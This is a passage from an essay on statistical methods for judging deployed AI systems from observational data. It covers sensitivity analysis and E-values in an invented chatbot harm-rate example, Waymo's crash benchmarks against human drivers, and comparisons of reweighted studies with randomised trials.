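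Even a suitable control can respond much less strongly than the harm rate. In the earlier example, the share of acute crises among sensitive conversations halved from a ninth to an eighteenth, and neither log recorded the change. A's harm rate on sensitive conversations would fall by 25%. If people in an acute crisis are twice as likely as the others to ask for a self-harm picture, the rate of such requests among the people behind those conversations would fall by only 5%. Penning de Vries and Groenwold note more generally that a small bias in the control can accompany a large one in the main comparison, and that two opposite biases can cancel in the control without cancelling in the main comparison.

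A failed test is also hard to interpret. A rise in requests to the image tool could come from a hidden change in the users, a new way of counting requests, or a change in who appears in the log. The rise is a reason to investigate, but subtracting it from the main result requires much stronger assumptions.

Bots and colleagues warn that negative controls can be poor at detecting errors that hide real differences, such as misclassification. They suggest that positive controls, where an effect is known to exist, may work better. If a randomised test once showed that a new filter cut A's harm rate by 30%, the analyst can apply the weighted before-and-after comparison to the month when everyone got that filter. The estimated reduction should also be about 30%. This check is especially useful when the developer wants to claim that B is no worse than A.

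### How much bias would change the answer

Sensitivity analysis assumes that some bias remains and calculates how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Zhu and colleagues describe a simple version in which the analyst subtracts an assumed bias, δ, from the estimate and from both ends of its interval. The tipping point is the smallest δ, in either direction, at which the interval includes zero.

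In the running example, the difference between B and A is −13.4 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from about −25.8 to −1.0. The tipping point is therefore 1.0 per 100,000. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) calls this quantity the G-value. A bias of 13.4 per 100,000 would mean that B had made no difference.

A tipping point of 1.0 per 100,000 is only 1.5% of A's estimated rate. The 9% drift in the placebo comparisons would amount to about 6 per 100,000, six times the tipping point. The hidden change in acute crises shifted the estimate by 15 per 100,000, enough to reverse the result. If several harms came from the same users, the interval corrected for this might include zero even before any bias was subtracted.

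The bias shift covers every source of error, whether the 1.0 comes from a new filter, a missing covariate or a changed grader. A regulator can also compare the shift directly with the harm rate. Its weakness is that somebody has to judge which values of δ are plausible. Zhu and colleagues recommend fixing the range in the analysis plan, and placebo periods are a sensible basis for it.

### The E-value

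The E-value expresses the same doubt as the strength of a hidden confounder. It comes from a formula by Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*. Earlier methods, beginning with 1950s work on smoking and lung cancer, often assumed a single confounder with two values. Ding and VanderWeele's formula works for any number of confounders of any type. Here it uses two quantities:

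- u, how many times more common the hidden factor is in one month than in the other, among conversations with the same recorded covariates
- v, how many times higher the harm rate is with the factor than without it, under the same model

Hidden confounding can then change the ratio of the two harm rates by at most a factor of

u × v/(u + v − 1)

To turn an observed ratio of 0.80 into a true ratio of 1, this factor must be at least R = 1/0.80 = 1.25. The E-value is the answer when u and v are equal:

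E = R + √(R × (R − 1)) = 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25) ≈ 1.81

The E-value for the upper end of the interval (0.988 before rounding) is 1.12. So a hidden factor that is 12% more common in one month and raises the harm rate by 12% could remove the statistical significance.

The factors don't have to be equal, and for a complete switch they usually aren't. The next table gives other combinations.

| How many times more common the factor is in one month (u) | Effect on harm needed to bring 0.80 to 1 (v) | Effect on harm needed to bring 0.99 to 1 (v) |
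|---|---|---|
| 1.12 | Impossible | 1.12 |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 1.04 |
| 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Present throughout one month, absent from the other | 1.25 | 1.01 |

The last row matters most for AI logs. A filter introduced on the day of the switch applies to all of B's conversations and none of A's, so u is infinite. The filter only has to cut harm by a fifth to account for the whole difference between A and B. An E-value of 1.81 could lead readers to think it would take a much stronger factor.

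For other confounders, the formula can overstate the distortion because it doesn't account for how common the factor is. Acute crises had u = 2 and v = 10, which gives a maximum distortion of 1.82. The actual distortion among sensitive conversations was 200/150 = 1.33, because only a ninth of those conversations came from people in an acute crisis. It would have reached 1.82 only if everyone had been in an acute crisis during A's month.

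### Bounding who writes in which month

Two related methods limit only how strongly a hidden factor predicts which log a conversation belongs to. Paul Rosenbaum developed one of them for matched pairs, and Kireyev used it for refusals. Its parameter, Γ, is the largest factor by which the odds of treatment could differ between two conversations with the same recorded covariates, so Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. The analyst assumes the worst about how the hidden factor affects the outcome and raises Γ until the result is no longer statistically significant.

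Suppose the analyst matches each of B's 250,000 conversations with one of A's of the same kind. About 134 pairs would contain a harm only under B and about 167 only under A. If the models were equally harmful and Γ were 1, each of these 301 harms would be equally likely to come from either month. With Γ = 1.25, the hidden factor could make each harm up to 1.25 times as likely to come from A's month as from B's, which is enough to explain the whole imbalance. A one-sided test at the 5% level stops rejecting equal harmfulness at a Γ of about 1.02.

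Kireyev treats a Γ of 3 or more as strong and regards results below 1.5 as suggestive at best. By that standard, the comparison of A and B, with a Γ of 1.02, is very fragile. More data can raise its Γ to at most 1.25, because the limit for rare harms is the ratio of A's harm rate to B's. To reach a Γ of 3, B's harm rate would have to be less than a third of A's.

The marginal sensitivity model applies the same idea to weights. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) defines its parameter, Λ, as the largest factor by which measuring the hidden confounders could raise or lower a person's odds of treatment, given their recorded covariates. In our case, the correct weight for one of A's conversations is between w/Λ and w × Λ, where w is the estimated weight. Because harms are rare, A's weighted rate could be anywhere from 67/Λ to 67 × Λ, provided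 the weights still reproduce B's recorded mix of traffic. At Λ = 1.25 the range is 53.6 to 83.8, and its lower end equals B's rate.

These ranges don't yet account for sampling error. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) accounts for it by resampling the data many times and finding the lowest and highest possible estimates in each sample. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) extends the approach to data with both hidden confounding and poor overlap, which could occur together for new agentic tasks.

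Γ and Λ suit changes in who writes to the chatbot. The bias shift is better when a filter or grader changed for everyone, because the date then predicts the model perfectly and no finite value of Γ or Λ is large enough.

### Judging the numbers

These thresholds are hard to interpret without an idea of how strong real confounders are. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, suggest comparing the E-value with the effects of the covariates that the study recorded, or with earlier studies that measured the missing covariate. In the running example, sensitive conversations were three times as common in B's month and twenty times as likely to end in harm under A. Both figures are far above 1.81, so a hidden confounder of that strength is plausible.

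This comparison can be too harsh, because recorded covariates may already account for part of a hidden factor's influence. Deliberately leaving out a known confounder gives another benchmark. *Impact of Integrating Machine Learning in Comparative Effectiveness Research of Oral Anticoagulants*, a study of drugs that prevent blood clots, repeated its analysis without age and sex to see how a strong missing confounder would affect the E-value. If we leave out the topic of the first message, the ratio moves from 0.80 to 1.85, a factor of 2.3. A hidden confounder would need to shift the ratio by a factor of only 1.25 to remove B's apparent advantage.

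For changes over time, however, A's month-to-month variation in the placebo comparisons is a better benchmark than recorded covariates, especially when supplemented by a list of everything the company changed at the switch. Covariates such as topic and account age are a poor benchmark because they don't measure how much a revised system prompt alters a model's behaviour.

Researchers often calculate E-values without making any such comparison. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found 87 papers that presented 516 E-values. According to VanderWeele and Mathur, only 34 of the papers named specific confounders missing from the analysis, and 33 gave an E-value for the estimate but not for its interval. Among the papers in which researchers considered confounding unlikely to affect the results, at least a quarter had an E-value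 of 1 for the interval, meaning that the interval already included no effect. *State Trends of Cannabis Liberalization as a Causal Driver*, a study of testicular cancer, describes an E-value of 1.25 as the usual minimum for a potentially causal relationship. The E-value of 1.81 in our example exceeds that minimum, even though the crisis example shows how a plausible hidden change could reverse the result.

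*Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* (Ioannidis, Tan and Blum, 2019) argues that the E-value adds no information because it rises almost in a straight line with the effect estimate. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum also fear that calculating it automatically gives researchers an excuse not to think about confounding. VanderWeele and Mathur agree that E-values are misused but say they have never proposed a cut-off. They defend reporting E-values by noting that 52 of 69 similar papers without them apparently didn't discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

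The objection about information is correct, since anyone who knows the ratio of 0.80 can work out the 1.81. The calculation is still useful for translating the ratio into a strength of confounding, if the analyst then names a factor and asks whether it could be that strong. But VanderWeele and Mathur write that when three or four important known confounders are missing, a reasonable estimate probably isn't possible. Chatbot logs only partly record intent, vulnerability, skill and stakes. Whether these count as missing confounders depends on whether their mix changed between the two months, which is more likely around a heavily publicised launch than between two ordinary months.

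## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has made the most developed public use of a reweighted external control for a deployed AI system. The new system is Waymo's software, the old system is local human drivers, and the harm is a crash. People kept driving after Waymo arrived, so the data for both systems can come from roughly the same years.

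Driverless taxis are hard to compare with human drivers mainly because they don't drive in the same places or at the same hours. Place matters a lot, since drivers on surface streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

### Weighting cells instead of single cases

A chatbot log records every conversation, harmful or not, but nobody has such a log for human driving. States record each crash that the police report and only estimate the total miles driven on each road. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody knows how many miles drunk people drove without crashing, so an analyst can't weight on drunkenness. Analysts can only weight on variables available for both crashes and miles, mostly the area and the type of road.

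The analyst therefore divides the map into cells, calculates the human crash rate in each one, and averages those rates in proportion to the fleet's miles. Here is an invented example:

| Cell | Human miles | Human crashes | Human crashes per million miles | Fleet miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 100 million | 800 | 8 | 6 million |
| Suburbs | 900 million | 2,700 | 3 | 4 million |
| Both | 1,000 million | 3,500 | 3.5 | 10 million |

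Human rate on the fleet's mix of miles: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0

A propensity score gives the same answer if we treat each mile as a unit. The fleet drove 6 million of the 106 million downtown miles, so the propensity score e is 6/106 and the odds weight e/(1 − e) is 6/100. In the suburbs the odds weight is 4/900.

Weighted human crashes: (6/100) × 800 + (4/900) × 2,700 = 60

Weighted human miles: (6/100) × 100 million + (4/900) × 900 million = 10 million

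Dividing 60 by 10 gives 6.0 per million miles again.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo's benchmark starts from the police-reported crash rates in Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues' *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*. It covers only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's taxis use, so it excludes freeways.

In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) added weighting by cell. They divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, assigned crashes from 2022 and estimated traffic to each cell, and weighted the cells by how 21.9 million Waymo miles were distributed among them. Overlap was almost complete, since only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles fell in cells without traffic figures.

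Weighting raised the human rate of police-reported crashes in San Francisco by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, and raised the rate by 14% in Phoenix and 21% in Los Angeles. Weighting doesn't always favour Waymo. It left the rate of serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles almost unchanged and lowered the San Francisco benchmark in the early months, when the cars drove mostly in a quieter district in the southwest. A fixed citywide benchmark would have overstated the fleet's safety at first and understated it later.

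The comparison also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. American drivers had about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A driverless taxi that hits a private car adds one crashed vehicle to the fleet's count, so the fleet's rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous.

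Crashes involving driverless cars are also more likely to be reported than those involving human drivers. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, requires operators of driverless cars to report even minor crashes, but it estimates that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Correcting for this means dividing the human injury-crash rate by 0.68, the share reported, which raises it by 47%. Waymo corrects for under-reporting of crashes with any injury, but not of those with serious injuries or airbag deployments. The 32% is a national estimate with no confidence interval, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ from city to city.

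### The figures through June 2026

By the end of June 2026 the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's public safety hub gives these rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
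| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Without the under-reporting correction, the injury benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%.

The last row represents three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. The exact Poisson interval, which Waymo uses for its rates, runs from 0.6 to 8.8 for three crashes, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99% if we treat the benchmark as known. Chance adds little uncertainty to the human benchmark, which covers billions of miles. The fleet has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone. At the national rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles.

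The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mainly because the human benchmarks differ so much. Waymo's rates in the two cities are 0.86 and 0.67 per million miles, while the human rates are 2.49 and 6.71, so any check of the result should begin with the benchmarks.

### Adjusting for the time of day

The hub's benchmark doesn't account for time of day, because its traffic figures are annual averages. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used commercial data on traffic volumes to account for it in four counties. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. According to Waymo, people drive 1.5% of their miles in those hours, and its fleet drives about four times that share.

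Adjusting for place and time together raised the human benchmark to between 1.41 and 1.71 times the overall rate. Over 127 million miles, the fleet had 82% fewer injury crashes than this adjusted benchmark (95% interval 77% to 88%), 86% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. Without either adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would have been between 69% and 75%.

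The small hours alone probably account for a modest part of the adjustment. If the crash rate in those hours is four times the average, and the fleet drives 6% of its miles then instead of 1.5%, the benchmark rises by about 14%. The fleet also had significantly fewer injury crashes and airbag deployments in every time window, so no reweighting of those windows could reverse the result. This is a stronger reason for confidence than any particular set of weights.

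### An outside study from the insurers' institute

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) adjusted for under-reporting by removing the minor crashes from the driverless cars' count rather than raising the human count. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund.

The three researchers began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of the incidents because they happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or weren't really crashes. For the remaining 736, they read the operator's account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. At least two researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion.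 They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups, which made up 22% of the 736.

Waymo cars with no human driver were involved in 64 of these crashes over 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas and years was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

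Reading accounts this way is subjective, and another reader might classify some of them differently. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar rule and got 26.8%, compared with the IIHS team's 21.6%. If the whole difference applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, the reduction would be 60% instead of 68%.

Teoh and colleagues checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the records. They found such signs in 16% of the crashes they had coded "no", 42% of the "maybes" and 68% of the "yeses", and took this to mean that their method was conservative. The percentages rise as they should, but because the "no" group is by far the largest, they imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 the team counted. The police can attend a crash without anybody filing a report, so 180 isn't necessarily the better figure. Using it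 would raise Waymo's rate from 0.32 to about 0.36 times the human rate.

### Why the two sets of figures differ

The gap between 68% and 82% comes largely from which crashes are counted. The IIHS study includes every crash serious enough to report, even those with only property damage. For crashes with a known nonfatal injury, it found an 81% reduction, close to Waymo's figure but based on only 14 Waymo crashes.

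The gap between the cities has more to do with the area from which the human drivers are drawn. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas without weighting by cell. Their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while the taxis stayed roughly within San Francisco County. The next table compares the IIHS team's Waymo rates with three human benchmarks, all in police-reported or reportable crashes per million miles. The last two benchmarks come from Chen and colleagues.

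| City | Waymo | Whole urban area | County | County, weighted by cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 (76% lower) | 4.31 (74% lower) | 4.91 (78% lower) |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 (35% lower) | 5.86 (73% lower) | 8.08 (81% lower) |

The benchmarks cover somewhat different years and vehicles, so the table is only a rough guide. In Phoenix the choice of benchmark hardly matters. In San Francisco the reduction ranges from 35% to 81% depending on the benchmark, and more of that difference comes from limiting the benchmark to the county than from weighting the cells within it. The county figure seems the better comparison for cars that hardly ever left the county.

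Differences between the cities affect the overall result less. Los Angeles supplied 41% of the human miles in the IIHS study but only 10% of Waymo's. Applying the cell formula with the four cities as cells lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction from 68% to 67%.

### How much bias the result could absorb

We can also combine the choices that are least favourable to Waymo. This means comparing the hub's count of every Waymo crash with an alleged injury, including minor ones, with the IIHS team's human injury rates, which cover whole urban areas and are not corrected for under-reporting. In the four cities that both sources cover, Waymo's rate is still about 53% lower. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in several ways, so the true reduction is probably a good deal larger.

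Some possible confounders remain. Each cell includes both quiet and busy streets, and the taxis may drive on one kind more than human drivers do. The taxis also stay off the road in heavy fog and rain. To explain the whole IIHS result, these confounders would have to distort the ratio of the crash rates by a factor of 3.1. In the running chatbot example, a factor of 1.25 was enough to explain the whole result.

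The taxis are also newer than most cars. Waymo cites an insurance study, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that addressed this with a second control group of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all cars and 90% lower than for the newer ones, so vehicle age seems to explain little of the reduction.

A bigger issue is that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS team's 64 crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Jang found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes above a severity threshold had injured somebody, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. For occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injuries, which is good evidence against the suspicion that empty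 cars produce most of the benefit.

Empty seats reduce the number of people hurt per mile, but whether that counts as bias depends on what is being estimated. Someone who wants to know the risk of riding in the taxi needs a rate for occupied cars, and nobody publishes the miles driven with passengers. A city official may care more about harm per passenger trip, which has to include harm on the empty miles between trips. If half the fleet's miles were empty, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.34 per million passenger-carrying miles, counting crashes with and without a passenger.

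Jang also shows that an operator's towing practices can make crashes look more severe than they were. In the federal files, only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159. Operators often tow a car that can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. Counting tows as a sign of severity made reversing crashes look ten times as common among driverless cars, relative to their other crashes, as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, there were no severe reversing crashes.

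### Who supplies and checks the data

Waymo employees wrote the benchmark papers described above, and the company also chooses which results to put first. In June 2025, Waymo narrowed the hub's main page to the more severe outcomes, saying that these measure safety most directly (Waymo, 2025). This is reasonable because police records of minor crashes are incomplete, but it also leaves out a less flattering result. In Waymo's study of its first 7.1 million driverless miles, which Jang summarises, injury crashes were 80% lower than the human benchmark, while police-reported crashes were 55% lower. The hub still offers figures for minor crashes as a download.

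The IIHS researchers did their own analysis, but the mileage came from Waymo and the operators wrote the crash accounts that the researchers read. Lin and colleagues describe this as a general tension in evaluating deployed AI, since the operator has the most complete data and may also have an interest in the result. An error in the mileage would have to be implausibly large to account for the whole 68% reduction, with the fleet having driven 16 million miles instead of the 50 million that Waymo published. Problems with the accounts are harder to spot, because a description can obscure which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but Jang's language model classified only seven that way from the operator's description.

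Jang's own method compares the mix of crash types rather than crash rates, so it needs no mileage data. In rear-end crashes above the severity threshold, driverless cars struck another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were struck, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often. This fits the IIHS team's estimate that Waymo cars rear-end others 91% less often than human drivers do. But Jang's method assumes that how often a car is struck depends only on how much it is on the road. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, doubt that any type of crash can stand in for mileage, since the software controls all of the driving, including how abruptly the car brakes.

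*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out fifteen recommendations that researchers have agreed on for such studies, covering validity, transparency and interpretation. One is to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. The same gain of 250,000 miles per crash is a 25% reduction in the crash rate when going from 750,000 to 1 million, but a 50% reduction when going from 250,000 to 500,000.

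The checklist grew out of a two-day meeting, according to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024). Its co-authors, who include Teoh and Kidd, came from Waymo, its then competitor Cruise, Swiss Re, universities and IIHS. Waymo and its main outside examiners therefore helped write the same rules, which makes their studies easier to compare but also means they could miss the same problems. Waymo has also published human benchmarks for fatal crashes before its fleet has driven enough miles to use them, so it can't pick a convenient benchmark later.

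### Which human driver is the right control

Waymo compares its cars with everybody who drives in the area, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This measures the taxis' effect relative to current driving. Teoh and colleagues defend the same baseline but point out that beating it doesn't make a car "safe", because the baseline reflects how people drive, not how well they could. A careful, sober driver can't conclude from an 82% reduction that a taxi is safer than their own driving.

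Estimating the new system's effect on the traffic it handles requires knowing who would otherwise have driven those miles. For someone leaving a bar at 2 a.m., that could be a sober ride-hailing driver or the passenger after four drinks, or the trip might not have happened at all. The assumed alternative has a large effect on the estimated number of crashes avoided. Waymo estimates that its fleet was involved in 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles than human drivers would have been at the same places and times, with 189 of the avoided crashes between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. If most night passengers would otherwise have used a ride-hailing service with sober drivers, the number avoided is smaller. No public data give crash rates for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across the same range of outcomes, so nobody can yet determine how much this would change the estimate.

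### What carries over to chatbots

Waymo's most useful practice to copy is publishing data by cell. Anyone can download the human crashes, human miles and fleet miles for each cell, then recalculate the benchmark or change it. A chatbot developer could do the same without releasing any conversations, by publishing the numbers of conversations and graded harms under A and B for each combination of topic, country and account age. It would have to merge very small cells to protect users' privacy. A separate team could also regrade a sample of the harms, as the IIHS researchers did with crashes.

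Other advantages of the driving comparison are harder to reproduce. An airbag either goes off or doesn't, so researchers don't need a grader to count those crashes. A street is about equally dangerous for any taxi, so location captures much of the risk, while the topic of a conversation captures much less. Human drivers are still on the road, so researchers can update the human benchmark each year, which they can't do for a retired model.

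Even with fresh data, benchmarks can change for reasons unrelated to safety. In the IIHS figures, the human crash rate in Phoenix rose by 22% from 2023 to 2024, although the number of crashes hardly changed. The rate rose because the official estimate of miles driven fell, possibly because of an error. A 22% shift makes little difference to a 76% reduction, but it could hide the whole effect of a typical chatbot upgrade or be mistaken for one.

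Finally, the hub compares software with human drivers, while a chatbot developer usually wants to compare two versions of its software. Waymo combines all its releases because each one alone would have too few crashes. By the sample-size formula used earlier for chatbots, showing that Waymo's injury crash rate is below the human benchmark takes about 3.6 million miles each of Waymo and human driving. Showing that a new release had cut Waymo's own rate by a fifth would take about 527 million miles on each release, nearly twice as many as the fleet has driven so far.

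## How reweighted comparisons have fared against randomised trials

Nobody has randomly assigned trips to driverless taxis and human drivers, so there is no trial to check Waymo's figures against. Researchers in other fields have tested the method by replacing a randomised trial's control group with people from outside the trial, adjusting for the recorded covariates, and comparing the result with the trial's. Economists and medical researchers have done this many times, and researchers at online platforms have done it a few times on a very large scale.

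### Job training in the 1970s

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known check in 1986. A US programme called National Supported Work had given people with very poor job prospects up to a year of training, and had randomly assigned about half of the applicants to a control group. Among men, the training raised 1978 earnings by $886. LaLonde then replaced the randomised controls with men from two national surveys and applied the standard regression methods of the time. The estimates varied widely between methods, and many were large and negative. Checking how well each model fitted the data did little to identify those whose estimates were close to $886.

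The men in the surveys were very different from the trainees. In 1975 the trainees had earned about $3,000 on average, compared with $14,000 for the men in one survey and $19,000 in the other. In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba limited the analysis to trainees whose 1974 earnings were also on record, and used propensity scores to find survey men who resembled them. Their estimates came close to the randomised trial's estimate of $1,794 for this subgroup.

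*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, by Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu, reassesses this result with methods ranging from simple regression to doubly robust machine learning. All the methods adjust for the same ten covariates, which describe each man's age, schooling, race, marital status, and earnings and unemployment in 1974 and 1975. The table shows the estimated effect of training on 1978 earnings.

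| Source of the controls | Raw difference | Adjusted estimates | Randomised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | −$8,497 | All positive, several close to the trial | $1,794 |
| The same, trimmed | $1,483 | Centred around the trial's answer | $1,911 |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics | −$15,204 | $4 to $2,420 | $1,794 |
| The same, trimmed | −$1,505 | All negative | $306 |

Trimming removes some trainees from the comparison, so it also changes the trial's estimate. With the first survey, adjustment removed an error of more than $10,000. With the second, trimming brought the methods' estimates closer to one another but not closer to the trial's, although the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance.

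Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, estimating the "effect" of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began. Every method found a large negative effect with both surveys, even after trimming. The placebo test can't adjust for 1975 earnings as the main analysis does, so the main estimates could still be right. But without the trial, nobody would have had good reason to trust them. When Imbens and Xu applied modern methods to LaLonde's original sample of men, which has no 1974 earnings, most again gave negative estimates.

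Estimates that got the average effect right could still get the effects on individuals wrong. With the untrimmed first survey, the predicted effects for individual trainees ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the randomised data. An analyst of chatbot logs could similarly get B's overall effect right but misjudge which topics had become more dangerous.

### Drug trials repeated with insurance records

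Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, report the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using US insurance claims. For each trial, the team wrote a protocol that followed the original as closely as the data allowed, and registered it before comparing outcomes between the drugs. They then used propensity scores to match patients who started one drug with patients who started the other, aiming to balance the two groups on more than 100 characteristics.

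The next table shows five of the results. Each figure is the outcome rate with the new drug divided by the rate with the comparison treatment.

| Trial | Condition | Claims, unadjusted | Claims, adjusted | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| RECORD1 | Blood clots | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
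| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

The full list has 29 such ratios. Adjustment moved 21 of them closer to the trial's result, moved seven further away and left one unchanged. The median gap between claims and trial fell from a factor of 1.31 to 1.13. But seven adjusted estimates were still off by more than a factor of 1.25, which is enough to erase B's apparent advantage over A in the running chatbot example. Chance accounts for some of these gaps, because both the trials and the claims analyses have sampling error.

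By the project's own measures, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82. The adjusted estimate fell within the trial's 95% interval in 66% of cases, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance in 75%. This second test is easy to pass when the data are imprecise. For example, a kidney disease trial found a ratio of 0.61 and the claims data gave 0.80, which counts as agreement because the interval around the 0.80 ran from 0.52 to 1.26.

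Agreement was much better for the 16 trials whose design the team could imitate closely. The correlation was 0.93 for those and 0.53 for the others, though the team drew up this division after seeing the results. In Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials*, three design differences account for most of the disagreement beyond chance:

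- Some trials started treatment in hospital, where claims don't record drugs. The database analysis had to begin at the first prescription after discharge, so it missed the early effects.
- Some lung disease trials, including IMPACT, made patients stop their usual medication on joining. That can cause a temporary worsening, and it isn't part of ordinary care.
- Some drugs took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often stopped taking them too soon.

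In these cases, the claims analysis estimated a somewhat different effect from the trial, and adjusting for more covariates wouldn't have helped. Heyard and colleagues chose the three differences from ten candidates using only 29 pairs of results, so the explanation is tentative. Ordinary confounding probably mattered too. For SAVOR-TIMI, the team had to use patients on a much cheaper class of drugs in place of a placebo group, and they expected the two groups to differ in income and other social factors that claims data record poorly.

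The project also shows that negative and positive controls can miss most wrong results. The team checked 35 control outcomes for which they knew roughly what to expect, and 83% came out as expected. The adjusted result differed from the trial's by more than chance could explain in six cases, and in five of those the control outcomes looked fine.

A broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found weaker agreement across 106 pairs of trials and imitations from 49 studies. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closer imitations. On average the imitations were neither too favourable nor too unfavourable, but 41% of the estimated ratios differed from the trial's by at least 20%, so a company or regulator with only one comparison cannot assume its error is small.

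### Replacing a trial's control arm with health records

Most of the claims studies replaced both arms of a trial, but a comparison of A and B more closely resembles a study that keeps the patients who got the new drug and replaces only the control arm. *Electronic Health Records used to derive Control Arms for Single-Arm oncology trials* (Duran-Pacheco, 2019) presents one such study, by Carrigan and colleagues. They compared survival in each of eleven experimental groups, from nine lung cancer trials sponsored by the drug company Roche, with survival among patients in a US health records database who had received the standard treatment.

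The researchers first applied as many of the trials' entry rules as the records allowed, leaving out those on life expectancy and other illnesses. They then adjusted for age, sex, race, smoking history, tumour type, stage at diagnosis, and the time from diagnosis to treatment. In nine of the eleven comparisons, the ratio of death rates came within 10% of the trial's. In the largest trial, it was 0.71 with controls from the records and 0.73 with the randomised controls.

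The clear failure was the comparison for onartuzumab, a drug that had little effect on survival. The trial's ratio was 0.89, but using external controls gave 1.43, which would mean the drug increased deaths by almost half. Only 55 patients received the drug in that comparison. Duran-Pacheco gives no cause for the failure and lists understanding "why and when" external controls don't work as a next step.

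This study's agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, for two reasons. Both versions of each comparison use the same treated patients, so any chance variation among them cancels out, and the ratios would be close even if both were far from the truth. Also, in eight of the eleven comparisons the trial showed no statistically significant effect, and it wasn't hard to get the same result from the records.

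Another attempt in lung cancer gave an estimate far from the trial's result. *Augmenting external control arms using Bayesian borrowing* reports a ratio of 1.53 with external controls, compared with 0.91 in the matched part of the trial. The suggested reasons for the gap are unmeasured confounding and differences in time period, follow-up and later treatment. Carrigan and colleagues avoided the time difference by using controls from about the same years as the trials.

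### Facebook's advertising experiments

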